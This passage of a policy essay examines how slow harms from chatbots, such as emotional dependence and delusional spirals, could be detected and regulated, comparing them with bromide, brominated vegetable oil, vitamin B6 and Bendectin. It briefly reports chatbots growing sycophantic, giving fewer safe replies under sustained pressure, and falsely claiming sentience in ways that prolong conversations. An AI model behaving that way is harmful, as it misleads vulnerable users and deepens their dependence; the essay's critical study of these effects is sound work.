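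The scheme would miss most gradual changes, because people cannot report a change they have not noticed. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over six months. Most had begun with tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into discussing their private lives. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one said. All 18 used chatbots for support at least once a week, so the study cannot show how common this drift is, but it suggests what a survey should ask.

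Doctors could notice some of these cases by taking a "technological history" when they assess psychiatric patients, as Au Yeung and colleagues recommend. This would take a few minutes, and doctors could have caught much bromism by asking the same kind of question.

### Testing long conversations

Developers can look for some problems before release by having one AI system play a user in a long conversation with another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to strengthen. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. An independent study, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), found that three openly available models gave fewer safe replies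 the longer a simulated user kept pressing for harmful information.

Developers can run these tests before anyone is harmed and repeat them for every new model. The tests can show whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic by the hundredth message. But they measure the chatbot's behaviour with simulated users, so they can't show whether real people lose friends or forget skills. Most also cover a single conversation, while a person may have several a day for years.

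OpenAI is also trying to make ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up across messages. OpenAI calls this a difficult, long-term challenge. So far the work covers only self-harm and harm to others, not dependence or lost skill.

### Monitoring by user group

Williams and Scurrell argue that companies mostly test chatbots with a typical adult in mind, and therefore miss harms to children, teenagers and old people. They propose three tiers of independent checks:

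1. Automated tests use simulated users of different ages and abilities.
2. Specialists, such as child psychologists and experts in ageing, investigate the problems these tests turn up.
3. Monitors follow real use and compare each group with its own baseline.

The third tier could detect slow harm. An average over all users can hide a change in a small group, just as grouping all progestogens together hid the risk from one of them. Longer sessions might be a good sign among adults learning a language but a worrying one among 14-year-olds.

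The baselines are a weak point. If monitoring starts after most teenagers have used chatbots for two years, the baseline will describe teenagers whom chatbots may already have changed. Kehoe made this mistake with lead when he mistook the typical level for the natural one. Williams and Scurrell also recognise that it is hard to separate a chatbot's effects from those of school, family and money, or the effects of age from those of growing up in a particular generation.

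Their rules for raising an alarm are in tension. They want a single severe incident to trigger action where many minor ones would not, but they also want regulators to add up minor signals to detect accumulating harm. Adding up signals is essential for slow harms, because each sign will look minor on its own.

Dividing users into groups also produces more false alarms. With six age groups and five measures, there are 30 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm each time the monitors check.

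### Linking use to health

Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share both their chat logs and their medical records, since neither is enough alone. The researchers would record each volunteer's health and social life at the start, then follow everyone for several years, including those who stop using the chatbot. Unlike a one-time survey, this could show whether someone became lonely before or after they began using the chatbot heavily.

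By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, the panel would need about 3,800 heavy users and 3,800 light users to detect a rise in severe loneliness from 10% to 12%. A well-funded university could run a panel of that size. But users choose how much they talk to the chatbot, so confounding would remain a problem even with perfect records.

Researchers could also ask to study the companies' own logs. Handing over copies would seriously endanger privacy, so a company could instead run the researchers' program on its own records and return only totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. The program might measure how signs of attachment change with length of use. An inspector would need to check that the company had run the right program on complete data.

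Outside requests would matter because companies do not always investigate on their own. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its month-long trial with MIT.

### Withholding a feature at random

The most convincing test of a new feature is to give it to some users and delay it for others, chosen at random. Suppose a company plans to add a memory feature that stores everything users have told its AI. It could withhold the feature from a random group for a year and compare how many people in each group suffer a severe mental-health crisis. Because users would not choose their group, reverse causation and confounding could not easily explain a difference.

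If 0.10% of people have such a crisis in a year without the feature and 0.11% with it, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0011 × 0.9989] / (0.0001)² ≈ 1.64 million.

The company would then expect about 1,640 crises in the group without the feature and 1,810 in the group with it. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 59 in either direction, so a gap this large would usually stand out. Across 900 million users, the same rise would mean 90,000 extra people in crisis every year.

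Two groups of this size come to 3.3 million people, or less than 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The largest academic trials of AI's effects on users have had about 2,000 participants. One would expect two crises a year among that many people with or without the feature, so only a large provider can run this trial. The provider also has the least to gain from a bad result, so an outside body would need to approve the plan in advance and receive the results whatever they were.

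#### What could go wrong

The company would have to measure the outcome using a survey or hospital records, for example, rather than by counting worrying messages. A memory feature might lead people to talk more, which would give a detector more chances to flag them even if they were no worse off. If only one person in ten answered a survey, the company would have to assign about 33 million people to get enough replies, and it would need to check that the two groups were equally likely to answer.

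People without the feature may also get it elsewhere. If 30% of them used a rival chatbot with the same kind of memory, the difference between the groups would shrink from 0.010 to 0.007 percentage points, and each group would need 3.4 million people instead of 1.64 million. The trial also wouldn't detect harm that takes longer than a year to appear, or measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

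Companies already compare versions of their products. OpenAI, for example, tested whether users preferred replies written with or without the notes it uses to track danger across messages. But no developer appears to have published a trial that withheld a feature from ordinary users for months to look for harm.

### Privacy, consent, cost and false alarms

People often tell chatbots things they keep from their friends, and some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants expected privacy that the law does not give them. If users think someone is watching for signs of illness, those who most need help may stop asking for it. This is a strong argument against having more staff read conversations, but a weaker one against programs that return only totals. Even totals can identify people in very small groups, and the usual precaution of leaving out any count below about ten would hide some of the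 rarest harms.

Companies do not ask for special permission before giving a new feature to everybody, so it would be odd to require consent before they delay it for half their users. Linking somebody's chats to their medical records should require that person's consent, but this would bias the panel. A person who has begun to suspect that companies are spying on them will refuse to join or will drop out, so the panel would undercount delusions in particular. Asking each volunteer to name a relative whom the researchers can contact would help a little.

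The cost depends heavily on who runs the trial. A university that paid 3.3 million people $10 each to take part would spend $33 million, slightly more than Sentinel received in a year. The provider already has the users and would mainly lose some income from the delay. Human review is much harder to expand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages among the millions it is meant to check.

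Publicity could also cause a surge of reports to a Yellow Card scheme for chatbots, as it did with New Zealand's thyroid tablets. Regulators can limit the damage by treating a surge as a reason to run a trial or search the logs, and by deciding beforehand what result would count as a warning. If the response is to delay a feature for a few months, a false alarm does users little harm.

False alarms about individuals are more serious. If three quarters of the people a detector flags are well, as in the earlier example, its figures may still be useful for comparing two large groups, as long as it makes mistakes equally often in both. But a company that used it to alert parents or the police would be wrong about three in every four people it reported.

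## Warning labels and reminders

A regulator that learns of a slow harm can require a warning and leave the product on sale. This costs little and keeps the product available to people it helps, but it only works if users change what they do. A useful label gives a limit on how long to take the product, the early signs of harm, and an instruction to stop if they appear. The time limit matters most when the signs are easy to misread, because customers can follow it by counting days, without having to diagnose their symptoms.

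### The bromide caution

American packets of bromide carried a caution by 1974. The federal wording dates from 1938 at the earliest, when Congress first required drug labels to warn against unsafe doses and durations. The wording therefore came at least 69 years after Hammond's article.

The caution advises customers to follow the directions, not to give bromide to children, and not to use it themselves if they have kidney disease. It also advises them to stop taking it and see a doctor if a rash appears or if "nervous symptoms persist, recur frequently, or are unusual".

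The advice about kidney disease was sound, but the caution set no time limit, and few users developed a rash. People bought bromide for nervous symptoms, so a customer who still felt on edge after a month would probably conclude that their nerves needed more treatment.

Read literally, the caution would have protected that customer, since anyone whose nerves did not improve was supposed to stop, whatever the cause. It did not protect customers who felt calm and slept well, because they had no reason to stop even as the drug built up to a toxic level. Once unusual symptoms appeared, a customer might be too confused to act on the label.

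Regulators knew how to write stricter warnings. The federal list of recommended warnings, in a copy that FindLaw dates to January 2025, still includes the bromide caution and these others.

| Product | Time limit | Slow harm named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bromides | None | None |
| Phenacetin | 10 days of regular use | Kidney damage |
| Cobalt | 2 months | None |
| Irritant laxatives | Warns about "frequent or prolonged use" | Dependence |
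| Mercury for the skin | Warns about "frequent or prolonged use" | Mercury poisoning |
| Silver | Warns about "frequent or prolonged use" | Permanent discoloration |

A limit on consecutive days would not have been enough for bromide. It has a 12-day half-life, so a customer who repeatedly took it for a week and then stopped for a week would eventually reach about 60% of a daily user's peak level. The label would have had to limit the total dose over a month. At 80 grains a day, a 60-kilogram woman could have taken bromide on three days in every 30 and stayed just below 500 milligrams per litre, the level listed as toxic. But a limit that strict would probably have made bromide useless, because the FDA's panel found that a single dose had no effect, and three days' use might not have helped her sleep either.

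### Aspirin and cigarettes

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, usually in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. American health officials first cautioned doctors about a link with aspirin in 1980. In 1982 the government proposed a warning label, then shelved it after aspirin makers objected and asked for more research. A government pilot study published in 1985 found that 28 of 30 children with the syndrome (93%) had taken aspirin or a related drug during the earlier illness, compared with 46% of similar children without the syndrome. The label became compulsory in 1986.

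Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to about 200 in 1984, about 100 in 1986 and 36 in 1987. Most of the fall came before the compulsory label, when parents could learn of the danger only from doctors, pharmacists, the news and a few voluntary notices. The drop after 1986 is consistent with the label having helped, but the 1985 study also received publicity, and case numbers vary with the severity of the flu season. The delay mattered because doctors reported roughly 600 more cases from 1983 to 1986, and nearly a third of children with the syndrome died.

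This warning had advantages that a label for a slow harm often lacks. Parents did not have to recognise a symptom or keep count of anything, and they could give paracetamol instead. The illness might affect the child's judgement, but the parent was the one reading the label.

Cigarettes are closer to a slow harm. American packets have carried a text warning since 1966, but every smoker saw it at once, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Comparing text with pictures is easier. In a trial published in 2016, a team led by Noel Brewer randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to get either pictures of smoking-related harm or text warnings on their packets for four weeks. In the picture group 40% tried to quit, against 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week, a difference of one person in every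 53.

The effect may not last. In a 2021 trial of 357 smokers in San Diego, three months of picture warnings gave people a lower opinion of their cigarettes but did not change how much they smoked. But the trial was small and could have missed an effect the size of the one Brewer's team found. Still, even a small effect is worthwhile across millions of smokers, and pictures cost almost nothing to print.

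### Vitamin B6 in Australia

Many supplements contain vitamin B6, which can damage the nerves of the hands and feet if people take too much. Adults need less than 2 milligrams a day. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), used to require a warning on products that supplied more than 50 milligrams a day. According to its *Medicines containing vitamin B6*, the TGA lowered that threshold to 10 milligrams in March 2022. The warning tells users to stop taking the product and see a health practitioner if they notice "tingling, burning or numbness".

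This label is much better than the bromide caution because it names specific early signs. It has no time limit, and a suitable one would be hard to choose because people who rang a poisons centre in New South Wales with symptoms had been taking vitamin B6 for anywhere from two weeks to ten years. Users may also mistake the signs for a vitamin B6 deficiency, which causes similar nerve symptoms, and take more of the supplement that is harming them.

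The TGA's *Notice of final decision to amend (or not amend)* (2025) records 250 reports of nerve damage by 31 October 2025, 208 of them since the start of 2023. A label that helps people connect numbness with a vitamin should increase reports, at least at first, so the rise doesn't show that the stronger label failed. More than half of the 250 reports arrived in 2025, when the TGA published a proposal to restrict sales.

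A better-documented weakness is that many people did not know they were taking the vitamin. Manufacturers add it to magnesium and zinc products, and some labels list it only by a chemical name, such as pyridoxine hydrochloride. People who took several products could exceed a safe total without exceeding the dose on any packet.

The TGA decided in November 2025 that, from 1 June 2027, customers will have to ask a pharmacist for products that supply more than 50 and up to 200 milligrams a day. The change affects at least 125 products. Higher doses already require a prescription.

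Of the 103 people who described their injuries to the TGA's consultation, 31 said they had taken less than 50 milligrams a day, although some companies had argued that only high doses taken for a long time cause harm. These people chose to write in, and only 12 of the 31 had a diagnosis or a blood test, so their accounts don't establish how common the harm is at low doses. Other submissions proposed selling the stronger products on open pharmacy shelves. The TGA refused because nobody would then have to advise the customer.

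The applicant wanted the restriction to start at 5 milligrams. Because it will start at 50, products with 40 milligrams each will stay on general sale, and someone who takes three of them will get 120 milligrams a day. Customers would have to add up the amounts themselves to notice, and they can do that only if every packet names the vitamin clearly. The TGA is considering clearer labels and plans a publicity campaign about combined doses.

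### The case against labels

People stop noticing a warning they see every day. This habituation is especially damaging when the harm is slow, because the user may have seen the warning hundreds of times before it becomes relevant.

There is little evidence on this for AI. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, and some took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can't have measured its influence well. Each person also saw only about ten texts, too few to show what happens after months.

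Companies have a reason to warn too often. California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025) suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they believe many customers will not need it. That is reasonable legal advice, but if every company follows it, users will see many pointless notices.

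In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. If every reply carried the same disclaimer, only about one in 1,100 would need it.

A label can also shift responsibility from the maker to the user. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked some lawsuits by smokers, including claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertisements after 1969. The warnings had done little to stop people smoking, but they protected the companies. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) notes that one aim of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models is to protect the company from legal harm. A company can give a useful warning for selfish reasons, but regulators should judge warnings by whether users act on them. Once a company has printed a warning, it has little reason to check whether they do.

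### Disclaimers in chatbot replies

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted replies in which the model said it was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of such replies fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

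The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general. The decline within OpenAI's models is more convincing, since GPT-4 gave a disclaimer in 16.5% of replies and GPT-4.5 in none. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, which makes a large difference to the figures.

| Study | Models | "Not a doctor" disclaimer | Advice to see a professional |
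| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 released in 2025 | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | 4, tested in July 2025 | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 41, in a 2026 study | 11% | 85% |

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested models on real questions that patients had sent to doctors online. The models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases, but only 27 of their 908 replies did not mention seeing a professional. Two raters had judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 77 of the 227 questions, and at least 91% of the replies to those 77 must have mentioned seeing a professional. People who are told to see a doctor about every rash may not take the advice seriously when it matters.

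*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the newest count and covers mental health. When the question came from a patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never gave a "not a doctor" disclaimer, xAI's Grok 4.6 gave one in 40% of replies, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. The rate also depends on how researchers ask. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of replies to Sharma and colleagues' mental-health questions, but in only 12% of replies to patients in *Curbside Chatbots*. There is therefore no single rate for chatbots, and the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

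The loss of these disclaimers probably matters less than it seems. "I am not a doctor" gives the user no action to take, and the man who ate sodium bromide would not have learned from it that the salt builds up in the body. A warning about the particular substance might have stopped him. Flathers and colleagues found that chatbots often give such warnings for well-known drugs. In their study, 541 replies about generalised anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two of these replies warned about dependence, gave a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice. Chatbots' warnings about sedatives are therefore routinely fuller than the bromide caution, but chatbots can give such warnings only about slow harms that doctors have already recognised.

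### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If the operator knows a user is under 18, it must show a reminder at least every three hours during a "continuing" interaction. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. Adults get only the notice that applies when someone could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours.

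New York's law, in force since November 2025, is closer to that draft. It requires operators of AI companions to tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

California's reminder to take a break, which appears after three hours of continuous use, is poorly suited to slow harm. A teenager who talked to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every day would spend more than 1,000 hours with it in a year and never see the reminder. OpenAI's figures suggest that few teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, so such a reminder would rarely appear. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state passed further laws to protect children online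 in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit is closer to what the bromide caution lacked, but it can also miss use that adds up over months.

#### Do the reminders help?

In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Karen Shen says that some users do not realise chatbots aren't real. Shen's team thinks reminders within the chat could help.

Experiments show that a label can change how people feel about a stranger. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised studies with 492 people. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a much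 smaller experiment, with 22 adults, in which people also confided more in a chatbot if they thought it was a person. These participants were meeting their partner for the first time and could be deceived about it, whereas someone who pays for a companion app already knows what it is.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that users can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Reminding an isolated person that their only confidant is not real could then make them more distressed. It could also encourage them to confide more, since a machine will not gossip or judge.

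*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives the second worry some support. It reports that the odds of deep self-disclosure were 11.35 times as high among people who saw the AI as non-human but also felt a similarity with it. The difference is smaller than the paper's phrase "eleven-fold increase in disclosure likelihood" suggests. If 10% of other people confided in the AI, an odds ratio of 11.35 would mean that 56% of this group did, which is five to six times the share. The finding also concerns people's existing views of an AI rather than the effect of an on-screen reminder.

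Nobody seems to have tested the legally required reminders on long-term users. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect dependence and on the best wording. A companion company could do this fairly easily by showing different wordings to randomly chosen users for several months. Until somebody does, there is a good case for a single clear notice at the start, because it prevents deception with little downside. The case for repeating it every three hours is much weaker, because a person can lose friends or skills through using a chatbot without ever mistaking it for a human.

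### A duration warning for AI advice

Such a warning cannot yet give an evidence-based limit, because trials of chatbot use have not found a safe number of hours or conversations. Users may also spend the same hour a day very differently, such as learning Spanish or going over the same quarrel. A warning could instead show users how much they have been relying on the chatbot for a particular question and list signs they can check. It might read: "You have asked about this decision on 12 of the past 14 days. If you are sleeping badly or have stopped discussing it with anyone else, talk to someone who knows you before you ask again."

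The count would help people like those Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, who had drifted into personal conversations without noticing. Advice to talk to someone doesn't help people who have nobody to talk to, so the message would also need to offer a helpline or a local service. It should appear rarely, or users will dismiss it as they do cookie notices.

Several people or organisations could trigger the warning, but each of them lacks something.

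| Who | What they can observe | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Sleep, mood and friendships | May not notice a gradual change |
| A relative or doctor | Changes in the person | Cannot see the chats, and a relative might misuse the power |
| The chatbot company | Every message on its own service | May lose money if people use it less |
| The maker of the phone or computer | Time spent on all chatbots | Does not know what the conversations are about |

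The company is the most practical choice to track use, since it already has the records. A regulator would have to set the threshold in advance, because a company that chose its own could set it so high that the warning rarely appeared. Someone who uses three chatbots might stay below the threshold on each, as with the three vitamin products. Only the device maker could easily add up the hours across all three.

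Reminders might work better if certain messages triggered them, rather than time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The study links these messages to longer conversations, not to harm, and people who are already absorbed may prompt the chatbot to send them. But a company that can detect its chatbot falsely claiming to be conscious should stop it from doing so, which would protect users whether or not they read warnings.

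## Withdrawing a product

If a warning does not change what people do, a company or regulator can reduce exposure directly. A recall brings back units the company has already sold, usually because they are faulty. A restriction keeps the product on sale but limits who can use it, how much they can use or for how long. In 2013, for example, Europe's medicines agency limited treatment with the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide to five days, according to *Antiemetic treatment of hyperemesis gravidarum in 1,064 Norwegian women*. A reformulation replaces the harmful ingredient, and a full withdrawal ends sales. The table gives the main American rules.

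| Measure | Who can order it | Evidence needed for an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Usually the company; the FDA can order recalls of food but not of most medicines | For food, a reasonable probability of serious harm |
| Restriction | The FDA, as a condition of a medicine's approval | The benefits would not outweigh the risks without it |
| Reformulation | The company, or the FDA by banning an ingredient | For a food additive, no reasonable certainty that it is harmless |
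| Full withdrawal | The company, or the FDA after offering a hearing | For a medicine, new evidence that it is not shown to be safe or effective |

A company can withdraw its own product without evidence of harm. A regulator needs less evidence to withdraw a food additive than to withdraw a medicine, because it does not have to weigh the additive's risks against a benefit to patients.

### Brominated vegetable oil

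In the 1920s, American drink makers began using brominated vegetable oil, a heavy oil that keeps citrus flavouring from floating to the top. The FDA at first listed it as generally recognised as safe, but removed it from the list in January 1970 because animal studies suggested that it damaged the heart. *Toxic effects of brominated vegetable oils in rats*, one study of this kind, found that heart muscle degenerated in rats whose food contained 0.5% of the oil, but not in those that got 0.1%.

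Drinks then contained about 150 parts per million of the oil. An industry association asked to keep using it at a tenth of that level, and in July 1970 the FDA agreed for three years while researchers did longer studies. In 1974 it extended the permission indefinitely, according to the history in the Federal Register. FDA's *Brominated Vegetable Oil (BVO)* explains that the later studies settled the concern about the heart. But when FDA scientists reviewed all the evidence again in 2014, they found that many studies were too poor to establish a safe level for long-term use. They saw no sign of a health threat from the permitted amount, and ordered new experiments.

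In the main study, *Toxicological evaluation of brominated vegetable oil in Sprague Dawley rats*, Woodling, Chitranshi and colleagues (2022) fed rats the oil for 90 days and found enlarged cells in the thyroid, the gland that controls the body's use of energy. At the highest dose, both sexes also had more of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

The FDA usually wants an additive to be harmless to animals at 100 times the amount people consume. It estimated a heavy consumer's intake at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The middle column below compares the rats' doses with that intake, assuming that a young rat eats 7.5% of its body weight a day.

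| Oil in the rats' food | Dose, as a multiple of a heavy consumer's | Statistically significant thyroid change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002% | 10 | Neither sex |
| 0.02% | 100 | Neither sex |
| 0.1% | 500 | Males |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | Males and females |

The oil roughly passes the test if only the significant results count. In its rule, the FDA also counts the changes in males at the two lower doses, and if those changes were real, the oil fails badly. They could be due to chance, although the FDA notes that they became more common as the dose rose.

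The FDA's other finding, which is harder to dismiss, was that brominated fats were still building up in the rats' bodies when the experiment ended. The agency estimated that the fats could persist for up to 587 days after the rats stopped eating the oil. If that is about five half-lives, the fats had reached only about 41% of their eventual level by day 90. A 90-day test would then be weak evidence of the effects on someone who drinks the same soda for twenty years.

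The FDA revoked its permission to use brominated vegetable oil in food in a rule that took effect on 2 August 2024, and gave companies until 2 August 2025 to comply. It only had to show that there was no longer a reasonable certainty of no harm, not that the oil had injured anyone.

#### The soda drinkers

Doctors had reported harm in people who drank huge amounts. McGill University describes a 63-year-old man with ulcerated lumps on his hands who had been drinking eight litres of a citrus soda a day for several months. His skin healed after he stopped drinking it.

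*Bromism from excessive cola consumption* (1997) describes the better-known case. A man who drank two to four litres of cola a day developed headaches, fatigue, unsteadiness and memory loss over 30 days, and eventually could not walk. Doctors had overlooked his high chloride reading and negative anion gap during an earlier hospital stay and visits to emergency departments. They then looked for a brain lesion because he had a drooping eyelid. His blood turned out to contain 3,180 milligrams of bromide per litre, and he recovered dramatically after dialysis.

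His diagnosis is convincing, but the cola is a doubtful explanation. In a 60-kilogram person, that level amounts to about 80 grams of bromide in the body. Four litres of a drink at the legal limit contain 60 milligrams of brominated oil. Even if the oil were pure bromide and none of it left his body, he would have needed more than three and a half years at four litres a day to take in 80 grams. Either the cola contained far more than the limit or he was getting bromide from somewhere else. The case is poor evidence that the permitted amount was dangerous.

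#### Why it took 54 years

The cost of replacing the oil cannot explain the delay. The FDA estimated that companies would spend $6.6 million to $16.6 million in the first year, and almost nothing extra after that. Substitutes had been in use for decades, and the European Union, Japan and Australia did not allow the oil in drinks. The agency received more than 40 comments on its proposal, and none opposed it.

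A more likely reason is that the 1974 permission had no end date. Makers lost nothing if the missing studies never appeared, and the FDA had no deadline for asking for them. Many large brands dropped the oil anyway as publicity grew. It remained in some cheap store-brand drinks, so by the end the people still exposed to it were more likely to be poor. No one knows whether the delay injured any of them.

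### Bromvalerylurea in Japan

Japan keeps brominated oil out of its soft drinks, but people there can still buy, without a prescription, a sedative that releases bromide. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* (Watanabe, Shiga and colleagues, 2025) describes a 19-year-old man who took one for nine months, increasing his dose from three tablets a day to 24. Worried about his future, he stopped abruptly. About a week later he hallucinated loud music and large spiders and had a seizure. Doctors gave him diazepam, a related but longer-acting sedative, and reduced the dose over nine days.

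Bromvalerylurea has a half-life of only about two and a half hours, but the body converts it into bromide, which stays for weeks. If a 60-kilogram person took three tablets a day, their bromide level would settle at about 60 milligrams per litre, well below the toxic range. At 24 tablets a day, it would reach about 500. People who become dependent on the drug can therefore go from a dose that keeps bromide at a safe level to one that poisons them.

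According to the entry published by Japan's medicines agency, the label of one such sedative, Wutt, already tells customers not to take it for long periods and to stop if they feel no better after five or six doses. The second instruction gives customers who feel better no reason to stop, and the same was true of the American bromide caution.

Watanabe and colleagues say that these products are being phased out, which is partly true. *The Usefulness of Reduced Anion Gap and the Possibility of Pupillary Findings* cites an earlier count of 207 non-prescription painkillers containing the drug. Japan's health ministry counted 67 in October 2025, along with two sedatives and four other products, in *指定濫用防止医薬品の指定について* ("Designating medicines to prevent misuse", 2025).

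Since May 2026 the government has restricted sales more tightly. Customers under 18 can buy only one small pack, containing at most five days' supply, or seven for painkillers. Staff must ask all customers what they have bought elsewhere, and ask anyone who wants more than one pack why. The age limit would not have applied to a man of 19, but the questions about multiple packs might have, because 24 tablets is more than a five-day pack of this sedative should hold.

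Researchers funded by the health ministry have asked whether the drug should remain approved. In March 2026 Tsugumichi Sato, a pharmacy researcher, urged a government oversight committee to press for an early review of whether such drugs should require a prescription. In June the ministry replied that it would first survey misuse and foreign rules. The ministry can end a medicine's approval after a re-evaluation if the medicine does not work, its harm greatly outweighs its benefit, or its quality makes it unfit for use.

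The misuse figures give the ministry a reason to deal with other drugs first. Over five years, Japan's poison centre received 1,360 calls about people who had deliberately misused a non-prescription medicine. Of these, 30 concerned Wutt and 162 concerned a cough remedy. But this count would not include someone who took a bromvalerylurea painkiller every day for headaches and slowly became confused.

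### Dependent users and worse substitutes

If Japan banned bromvalerylurea overnight, every heavy user would have to stop as abruptly as that 19-year-old did. A regulator can reduce the danger of abrupt withdrawal by announcing the date months ahead, telling doctors how to wean patients off the drug, and letting them prescribe it to those patients for a while.

Other users will look for a replacement. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush and inject. The new tablets worked as designed but did not help people who were already dependent, and many who had misused the old tablets switched to heroin. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later estimated that the switch to heroin caused one death for every death the new tablets prevented.

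Substitution doesn't always cancel the benefit of withdrawing a product. From 2005, Britain phased out co-proxamol, a painkiller that is very dangerous in overdose. A team led by Keith Hawton in Oxford estimated that about 350 fewer people died from it over the next three years, with little change in deaths from other painkillers, even though doctors prescribed more of them. Most co-proxamol patients wanted pain relief and had safer drugs available. So before withdrawing a product, it is worth finding out what people use it for and what they would switch to.

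### Bendectin

Withdrawal also works as a dechallenge of a whole population, as it did for clioquinol and SMON. If new cases continue at the same rate, the product was probably not the main cause. The best-known example of that result is Bendectin, a pill for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy.

Bendectin went on sale in the United States in 1956. It contained the antihistamine doxylamine, vitamin B6 and, until 1976, dicyclomine, a drug for stomach cramps. Millions of women took it in early pregnancy, when a baby's limbs and organs form. About 3% of all babies have a serious birth defect, so thousands of women who took the pill were bound to have an affected child by coincidence.

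After thalidomide, it was reasonable to ask whether Bendectin caused birth defects. Parents began to sue the maker, Merrell, in 1977, and eventually filed about 2,000 claims. The publicity seems to have generated more publicity. *Bendectin Tortogen Litigen* (1995), a review of the science, notes that some people thought the allegation must contain some truth or nobody would have sued, but that people may sue because they can win, whatever the scientific merit.

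Merrell stopped making the drug in June 1983, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance. The company later won nearly all the cases. One of them, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1993 that federal judges must check whether an expert's evidence rests on reliable methods.

#### What happened after 1983

*Bendectin and birth defects. II* (Kutcher, Engle and colleagues, 2003) compared yearly sales of the drug with national rates of particular birth defects from 1970 to 1992. Sales collapsed in the early 1980s, but the birth defect rates showed no matching change.

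How much this proves depends on how many women took the drug. Suppose a quarter of pregnant women took it and it doubled the risk of a certain defect. The national rate of that defect would fall by a noticeable 20% when they stopped. If the drug raised the risk by only a tenth, the rate would fall by about 2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. National figures rule out a large effect but not a small one. Studies that compared individual women who had taken the drug with those who had not also found no detectable increase in birth defects. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that Bendectin did not cause birth defects.

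Meanwhile, more American women went into hospital with severe vomiting. *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination* reports that the admission rate doubled. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* says it tripled between 1983 and 1988, with no such rise in Canada, where the drug stayed on sale. The loss of the only approved treatment is the obvious explanation, though changes in American hospital practice might explain part of the difference.

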